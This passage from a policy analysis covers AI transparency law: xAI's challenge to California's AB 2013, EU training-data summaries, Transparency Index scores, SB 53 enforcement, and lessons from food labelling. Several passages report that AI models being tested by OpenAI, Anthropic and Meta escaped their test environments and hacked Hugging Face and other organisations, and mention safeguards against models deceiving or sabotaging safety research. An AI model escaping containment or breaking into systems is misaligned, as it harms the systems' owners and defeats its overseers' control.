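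xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Several groups urged that court to use a more lenient test than Bernal had. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued for *Zauderer*, and the free-speech centre behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported relaxed review for laws that help accurate information about products reach the public.

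Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and one, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary protection. Meanwhile, Bernal has paused the main case, and xAI still has to comply with the law.

xAI and the state both have trouble keeping their arguments consistent. xAI claims that the law forces it to reveal its secrets and also that nobody can tell what the law requires. The state needs the summaries to be general enough to contain no trade secrets but detailed enough to help consumers. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems under a few broad sources. If that satisfies the law, xAI would lose little by complying, but a consumer could hardly use such summaries to choose between two models.

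The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the result. Sokhansanj warns that if judges accepted xAI's theory of free speech, it could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many older disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. A ruling based only on xAI's failure to identify a trade secret would affect few other laws.

### Open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights discloses the model's size and structure, but nobody can reconstruct a list of the training data from the weights. Regulatory regimes differ in how they treat this missing information.

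The EU exempts some open models from the Model Documentation Form. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or make very large companies ask permission. Meta's Llama licence wouldn't qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. Open developers still have to publish the training summary, which provides some information that isn't available from the weights.

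California's AB 2013 has no general exemption for open models. H.R. 8094 would exempt "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the term. If it covers only models with published data and code, the public would lose little information about training, though it still might not see test results on medical or hiring questions. If publishing the weights is enough, a company could avoid describing its data by letting people download the model. Congress could remove this incentive by making publication of the training data a condition of the exemption.

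Some developers already publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and copies of the model saved during training. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They published the code for rebuilding the dataset and respected the opt-outs that websites had in place in January 2025, even for pages that crawlers had archived years earlier.

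These projects show that developers can keep complete records of trillions of tokens and let outsiders inspect them. They are weaker evidence against the trade secret objection, because neither a charity nor a university has to earn back its costs by staying ahead of competitors. Both also relied mainly on public data, whereas a company that licenses a newspaper's archive usually has no right to republish it. The larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so its release doesn't show how safe it would be to document the most powerful models as fully.

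### A confidential registry

Governments can also collect information without publishing it. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models. In a confidential version, every developer above some threshold would file the same types of information, such as parameter count, training compute, data sources and test results, and only officials could read it.

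Unlike the AI Office, which generally has to request the documentation form, officials with a registry could compare all developers without first suspecting any of them. They might notice that one company had used ten times as much compute as the year before, or had skipped a test that all its competitors ran. China's filing system is somewhat similar and includes a public list of registered services.

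A confidential registry would answer most of the trade secret objection and part of the speech objection. It would reduce the cost to small firms only by exempting those below its threshold, and it would create the kind of archive that foreign spies want. It would also exclude outsiders who have found problems that officials missed. A journalist made Books3 searchable for authors, and an academic researcher found the abuse images in LAION-5B. Neither could have done so if the information had been only in a government file. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether officials were reading what they received.

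A registry can be limited to copyright. A 2024 bill by Representative Adam Schiff would have required developers to notify the Register of Copyrights of all copyrighted works in a model's training data before releasing the model, according to The Fashion Law. Congress never passed the bill.

### A subpoena for copyright owners

The TRAIN Act would let individual copyright owners request the information they need. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 7209, on 22 January 2026. The Fashion Law describes how it would work:

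1. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work asks the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena.
2. The subpoena orders the developer to hand over copies of the relevant training material, or records that identify it. It can cover only works that she owns.
3. The developer must respond quickly, and she must keep what she receives confidential.
4. If the developer doesn't comply, courts will presume that it copied her work unless it proves otherwise.
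5. A court can punish anyone who requests a subpoena in bad faith.

This procedure would help the novelist whose book is in a collection too small to be named in the EU summary. She could find out whether Tern's developer had used her novel without first suing for infringement, and competitors would learn nothing. It wouldn't help people with other concerns, such as a patient whose medical details are in the training data or a researcher looking for test questions.

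The penalty may also be too weak. The presumption would establish that the developer copied the book, but not that the copying was illegal, and Judge Alsup ruled in the Anthropic case that training on books was fair use. A developer confident of winning on fair use might rather let a court presume that it copied one novel than open its records. It would be less willing to take that risk if the records showed that it got the novel from a pirate library.

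The novelist would also need some basis for her good-faith belief. If the developer has published nothing about its data, she may have to rely on what she can get the model to output, such as a long passage from her book. A public summary that named the collection would give her a much better reason to ask.

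## How much have developers disclosed so far?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best long-run measure of what developers publish. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have produced it three times since October 2023. They choose one flagship model for each company and ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into building the model, 30 cover the model itself and its testing, and 36 cover its release and use.

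A company earns a point for an indicator if it has published enough information. The Index measures openness, not good conduct, so a company that discloses very low pay for its data workers still gets the point. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 their separate scores matched on 89% of 1,300 decisions. Companies see their draft scores and can send corrections or disclose more. These responses raised the average score by almost ten points that year. All indicators count equally, so a company gains as much from publishing its terms of use as from publishing its training compute.

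The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The first two editions used the same indicators, but in 2023 the researchers searched for the information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, calculate that information companies disclosed for the first time during this process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which accounts for much of the rise from 2023.

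### Why the average fell in 2025

The researchers changed both the companies and the indicators in 2025. The averages for different groups, calculated from the published scores, help to separate these effects:

| Group | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Nine companies scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 |
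| Companies scored in only one of the two years (5, then 4) | 62.6 | 21.5 |

About 11 points of the 17-point drop came from changes in which companies took part. Five fairly open developers left, including Microsoft and the team behind the StarCoder model, and four secretive ones joined: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI.

The other six points of the fall come from the nine companies in both editions, but the researchers had also made the test harder. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pretraining. Nobody can say how much of the six-point fall would have happened under the old indicators.

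Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to compile theirs. The average score of the other seven companies fell by less than two points. IBM's score rose by 31 points and that of Writer, which sells models to businesses, rose by 16, but the remaining five companies' scores fell by an average of 12.

Some of the decline doesn't depend on the scoring. Wan and colleagues compared what companies disclosed about the same subjects in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024, but no longer named a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data and compute it used for training. Meta published a long technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4. Several large developers did become more secretive, though by much less than the drop from 58 to 40.7 suggests.

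### Thirteen companies compared

The next table gives each company's total score in 2025, with the share of available points it earned on three subjects.

| Company | Total | How it acquired data | Compute | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 22% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% |
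| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero for describing the training data itself, a category that covers its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders could inspect or recreate it. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although journalists had reported many licensing deals.

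Developers also disclosed little about compute. Nine companies disclosed who supplied their computing power, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for training. Developers were most secretive about the models that outside experts believe took the most compute, which are the ones compute thresholds are supposed to cover.

Companies published much more about testing. Twelve of the 13 reported what their models could do, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only four to publish results on risks at the time of release.

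IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, whose lawyers ask where the data came from, and it estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. A company that has spent far more, and whose customers are mostly consumers, has more to protect and less to gain from disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published model weights but scored 32 or less, so publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest.

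Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), the latest edition on the Index's website, found that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers only how 13 organisations publicly document their models' effects after release. It describes progress as uneven and warns that developers increasingly share information privately.

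### The EU's training summaries

Wan and colleagues expected the EU's compulsory summaries of training content to make companies more open about data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been collecting and grading these summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues sorted their 242 assessment points under six qualities. Four of these, clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, make up the transparency grade. The other two, accessibility and comprehension, make up the usefulness grade, which measures whether people can find, understand and act on the summary. A summary could therefore score well on transparency but do little to help a publisher find out whether a crawler copied her site.

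None of the five summaries the researchers had found by 12 January 2026 came from a major developer. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries in March, though some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European think tank Open Future, suggests that companies were delaying because the AI Office couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026 and nobody wanted to publish a full summary first. It also suggests that they were reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data. These are an outsider's guesses about motives, but the timing fits the first one. Some developers may also have believed that their models had until August 2027 to comply, as older models do. Digital Watch's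 *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still working out which newer models the duty already covered.

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, counts 39 summaries and lists 20 models that seemed to need one but had none. It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

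The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. The researchers found summaries for roughly two-thirds of the models on their list in both counts, so the rise in missing summaries doesn't mean compliance got worse. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer they had found with a summary. The later list adds ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

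The researchers had graded 64 of the 80. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly minded developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. Some examples from the rest of the list:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Adobe, Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
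| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The list of models whose legally required summaries could not be found includes 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four each from OpenAI and IBM. IBM's inclusion is surprising because it earned a record score on the Transparency Index, for which it answered a university's detailed questionnaire.

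The list is preliminary, however, and some entries may be wrong. It includes Palmyra X5, which was already Writer's flagship when the Index chose its models in May 2025. If Writer was selling it in Europe by then, its deadline is August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. One summary can also legitimately cover several versions of a model. OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and whether that breaks the rules depends on how closely the two are related.

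### What the summaries leave out

The most serious fault the Lab found in August was that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Without that list, the owner of a news site can't check whether a developer crawled it, which is the check the template was best suited to. Some developers, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need in order to block them.

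Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but didn't say which of its dated snapshots. If they had, a publisher could look up her site in that snapshot. Without that information, she would have to search many snapshots and still wouldn't know which one the developer had used.

Some disclosures were also vague or incomplete. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, but not whether it had used them on the model in question. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a given date, without saying when it had collected the rest. In the illegal content section of its summary for Grok, xAI didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

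Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. Google grouped models into broad families, so readers couldn't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, which often revealed important differences.

Some of the vagueness comes from the template, which lets developers use broad size ranges and keep their licensing partners private. The template does call for the missing domains and crawler names, however, and has no general trade-secret exemption for either. The Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their duties. That seems fair for the missing domains, though a developer relying entirely on ready-made public datasets would have no crawled domains to list.

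### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the Office took a cooperative approach the previous year but now expects developers to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream developers.

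The EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern safety more than training data. They followed incidents in the summer in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, adds that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

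The AI Office briefed its advisory forum on enforcement on 16 November. A week later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic among the main developments. The Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision on any developer's training summary by early December.

### California's training data statements

California's AB 2013 has required developers to describe their training data since January 2026. Companies' voluntary descriptions from 2025 are a useful baseline. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 named three sources: public information on the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It also said OpenAI filtered the data to reduce personal information. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 was slightly more specific, listing public web data up to March 2025, private data from third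 parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

Both descriptions would partly meet AB 2013's requirements on sources, and Anthropic's also covers part of the collection period and hints at synthetic data. Neither gives even a rough number of data points, the date the company first used the data, or a direct statement of whether the data includes copyrighted material. The law requires all of these, so it could in principle have produced much new information.

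OpenAI's statement lists only a few broad sources for all the company's systems. A reader can't connect a source to a particular model, and the date of first use means little if it applies to every system. OpenAI has been more specific under the EU's template, publishing separate summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

xAI, which is challenging the law in court, said that its statement revealed no trade secrets, although it counts unusual sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods as potential secrets. By its own account, then, the statement leaves those three subjects vague, and the law asks about each of them. No court has yet decided whether so general a statement is enough.

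Even complete answers to regulators' questions would leave out how people made decisions about the data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that dataset transparency laws won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind the datasets remain hidden. Readers can't tell from a list of sources, for instance, why a company's filter removed most of the text in one dialect and kept nearly all of the text in another.

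### Late and missing test reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller version at the end of the month. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

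Google's explanation would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers. But within days anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, so the public would have been exposed to any danger while the test results were still private.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a report on safety testing. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say xAI hadn't tested for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had no way to judge the tests until xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

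OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said the model wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. Skipping the card may have been a sensible use of staff time, but OpenAI was deciding for itself when the public needed a report.

California's SB 53 has since made some of these decisions for companies by requiring developers above its compute threshold to publish a report by the time they release a new model. A company might still try Google's argument, since the statute doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as a release. But that description would be hard to defend for a product with millions of users.

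### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a report that OpenAI published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the company's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

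OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The allegation remains unproven. The two sides could have this argument without a leak because OpenAI had published both the promise and an account of what it did. But a developer has a lot of control over what an ambiguous promise means if it can clarify the promise in the same document that announces a release.

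In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the OpenAI incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

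### What companies publish readily and what they withhold

Companies readily publish what helps them sell a model or defend themselves if something goes wrong. All 13 companies in the 2025 Index published terms of use, a change log and a list of forbidden uses. Customers need these documents, which also make it easier for a company to blame a user who breaks the rules. Test scores attract customers and investors, which helps explain why companies publish more about what their models can do than about the risks.

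Eight companies in the Index listed the safeguards they had added after pretraining, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well those safeguards worked. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Ten disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their flagship models.

Information about training data and compute is the hardest to get, and companies give several reasons for withholding it. Anthropic's entry in the Index describes the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues that naming its data sources could help people poison them, and that competitors could work out its methods by combining a compute figure with details of the data and architecture. Wan and colleagues add that authors and publishers are suing several companies over the material they copied, a reason for withholding information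 that companies are less likely to volunteer.

Google's argument about combining figures is a fair reason not to publish every number together. It doesn't justify withholding the names of crawlers or the domains they visited, because site owners who know what to look for can already find the crawlers in their logs. Companies have been most secretive about the information that would best help people with a claim against them. So far, they have produced documents on this subject more readily than details in response to legal requirements.

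## Can disclosures be checked, and do they change what companies do?

A developer can fill in every field of a disclosure form and still give false information. If the company behind Tern stated that it had bought every book it trained on, an outsider would find it very hard to disprove. Even if the statement were true, disclosing it might not change how the company gets its next batch of books.

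Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, divide these problems into three gaps. A law has a specification gap if it requires information that doesn't serve its aim. It has an enforcement gap if nobody makes companies comply or checks what they write. It has an impact gap if companies publish accurate information but don't change what they do.

### What a check would need

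The paper sorts access to training data into levels. At the lowest level, the developer publishes documentation, such as a list of sources or a size range. With membership access, someone can find out whether a particular document is in the dataset. At higher levels, a checker can see a sample of the data or all of it. The EU and California require developers to give the public only documentation.

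An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs membership access, meaning a way to check whether a particular work is in the training data. Learning that the data includes copyrighted works would not answer her question, because almost every large dataset includes some. EU legislators chose not to require that much disclosure. The AI Act's preamble, which the European Commission quotes in its notice on the template, asks for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

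If the developer offered a search and it found no match, someone would still need the dataset to confirm the result. The author can't find out by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a line of it. Shen and colleagues also cite evidence that models can complete, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data. The search would also need a definition of a match, since looking for exact phrases would miss a translation.

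To find out how well Tern's data represent Slovene speakers, a Slovenian consumer agency would need the full dataset or a large random sample, which could still be a tiny part of the whole. If 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen documents were in Slovene, the agency could estimate the true share at between 0.8% and 1.2%. Someone other than the company would have to draw the sample, because the company could choose favourable documents. The author could not rely on the same sample to check whether her book was in the dataset. If the dataset held 10 billion documents, the sample would have a one in a million chance of including her book.

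Omissions are harder to catch than false entries. If a company names a dataset, a researcher can test whether the model was trained on it by comparing how well the model predicts text from that dataset with how well it predicts similar text from elsewhere. To find a dataset the company left out, the researcher first has to guess which one to test for.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission says the office's first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues". The office can fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying rules, according to ComplianceHub, a compliance website.

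The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4%, but it relies on national authorities to impose them, and some have been short of staff, whereas the Commission can fine AI developers directly.

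So far the Office is known to have used only its power to ask questions. In August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These companies hadn't published a training summary or hadn't answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine.

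Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the legal dispute over the AI Act's reach, which arises because the models escaped from a testing environment, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market.

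Access to a model would help the Office check a company's safety claims much more than its claims about training data. The Office could repeat a hacking test and compare its scores with the company's. To check a summary of the training data, it would have to request the company's records or a sample of the data.

### California's penalties

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risks, and by large developers about following their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million and exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith. The smallest company that could face the penalty has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

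AB 2013, the training data law, is weaker still. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. An honest summary of a company's training data might also help authors sue it for copyright infringement. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 violations, so a company with pirated books in its data might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

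Outsiders can check some promises by comparing public documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under SB 53, promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the February complaint, looked for those tiers in OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and found none. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The company said it was confident it had complied.

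If the Midas Project is right, the breach is a missing statement, which is the easiest kind to find. An investigator would need internal documents to show that a published test score was false.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can demand such documents, and he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Attorneys general could issue subpoenas long before SB 53, and a subpoena is a much better way to check a company's claims than reading its system cards.

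### Employees and auditors

Some false statements will be discovered only if an insider reports them. A model's answers don't show, for example, how much a company paid the people who labelled its data. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities or to certain colleagues, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

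The AI Office's new whistleblower tool accepts confidential reports from people who work with developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It isn't limited to safety staff, so an engineer who knew that a training summary left out a pirated library could use it.

An outside auditor can look at records without waiting for an insider to take a risk. Johnson (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

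One of those pitfalls is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and those plants then polluted less.

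Illinois and the EU's Code both require independence, but neither has adopted the central payment and random assignment that worked in Gujarat.

| Means of checking | Known use from August to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Office's requests for information | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by November |
| AI Office's evaluations, fines and withdrawals | None |
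| SB 53's penalties | None; a watchdog has alleged violations |
| California's investigative powers | A subpoena and a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Whistleblower channels | The AI Office has opened one; no published case |
| Illinois's mandatory audits | None; the duty starts in 2028 |

### What California still lacks

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) gives SB 53 a low rating for accountability because the law doesn't require independent audits. The analysis also notes that no single regulator is in charge.

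Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more sympathetic to the law in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, but they also find a good deal missing. They think California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, since the state can't verify companies' claims without them. They also want the government to hear about more serious incidents, and to prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

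SB 53 is meant to give officials early evidence of danger, but it didn't require a report of one of the clearest warnings so far, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Late amendments had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and the loss-of-control category requires death or injury.

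The state will have trouble building expertise because it recruits from the same small group of people as the companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another the state office that receives incident reports. Bonta is also adding AI specialists to his staff, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

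### Restaurant hygiene grades

Even if regulators could check every statement, companies might not behave any better. Disclosure has been compulsory in other industries for decades, and Los Angeles County's restaurant grades were long the favourite example of its success.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). The county's cities made posting compulsory at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had to show their grades with those that didn't yet. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. After comparing hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, the researchers concluded that grading had reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

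Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the result on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They used more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. When the researchers applied the original method to neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

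The reanalysis removes most of the evidence that the grades made people healthier, but it doesn't show that diners ignored them. The higher inspection scores could mean that restaurants became cleaner or that inspectors became more generous to those just short of an A. Ho also co-wrote the paper on the three gaps, which cites his earlier work on restaurant grading to warn that enforcing disclosure can take inspectors away from worse problems.

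### Nutrition labels

The evidence on food labels is better, especially for what manufacturers did. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings in New York supermarkets before and after labels became compulsory in 1994. Before the law, every low-fat dressing already had a label, but most of the fattier ones didn't. After it, the dressings with the most fat lost sales. Evidently many shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, though some economists predict that they would.

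*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%, but had no clear effect on how much saturated fat or fruit they ate. Manufacturers cut the trans fat in their products by 64% and the salt by 9%, though both figures come from only a few studies.

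The United States required trans fat on labels from 2006. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that Americans ate 78% less of it in 2012 than in 2003. Lawsuits, bad publicity and New York City's ban on trans fat in restaurants also contributed to the decline. Manufacturers could switch to other oils without most customers noticing, so removing trans fat was easier than explaining to customers why it was there. In 2015, after most companies had shown they could do without it, the FDA decided to ban the main source of artificial trans fat.

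Labels had these effects even though the FDA rarely checked them. Shen and colleagues report that 48% of products in a random sample in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. But anyone can send a packet of biscuits to a laboratory, and competitors can sue over false claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola. Disclosures about training data can't be tested in the same way, because buying a model doesn't let anyone measure what proportion of its training text came from pirated books.

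Companies can also respond to labelling rules by over-reporting. After the United States made sesame a labelled allergen, some manufacturers listed it on more products, since they risked little by doing so. A developer could similarly protect itself by writing that its data "may include" copyrighted, personal and licensed material of every kind, without giving readers any useful information.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

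In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical pollution. Factories with at least ten full-time employees that used listed chemicals above set amounts had to report how many pounds of each they released. The government published the first figures in June 1989.

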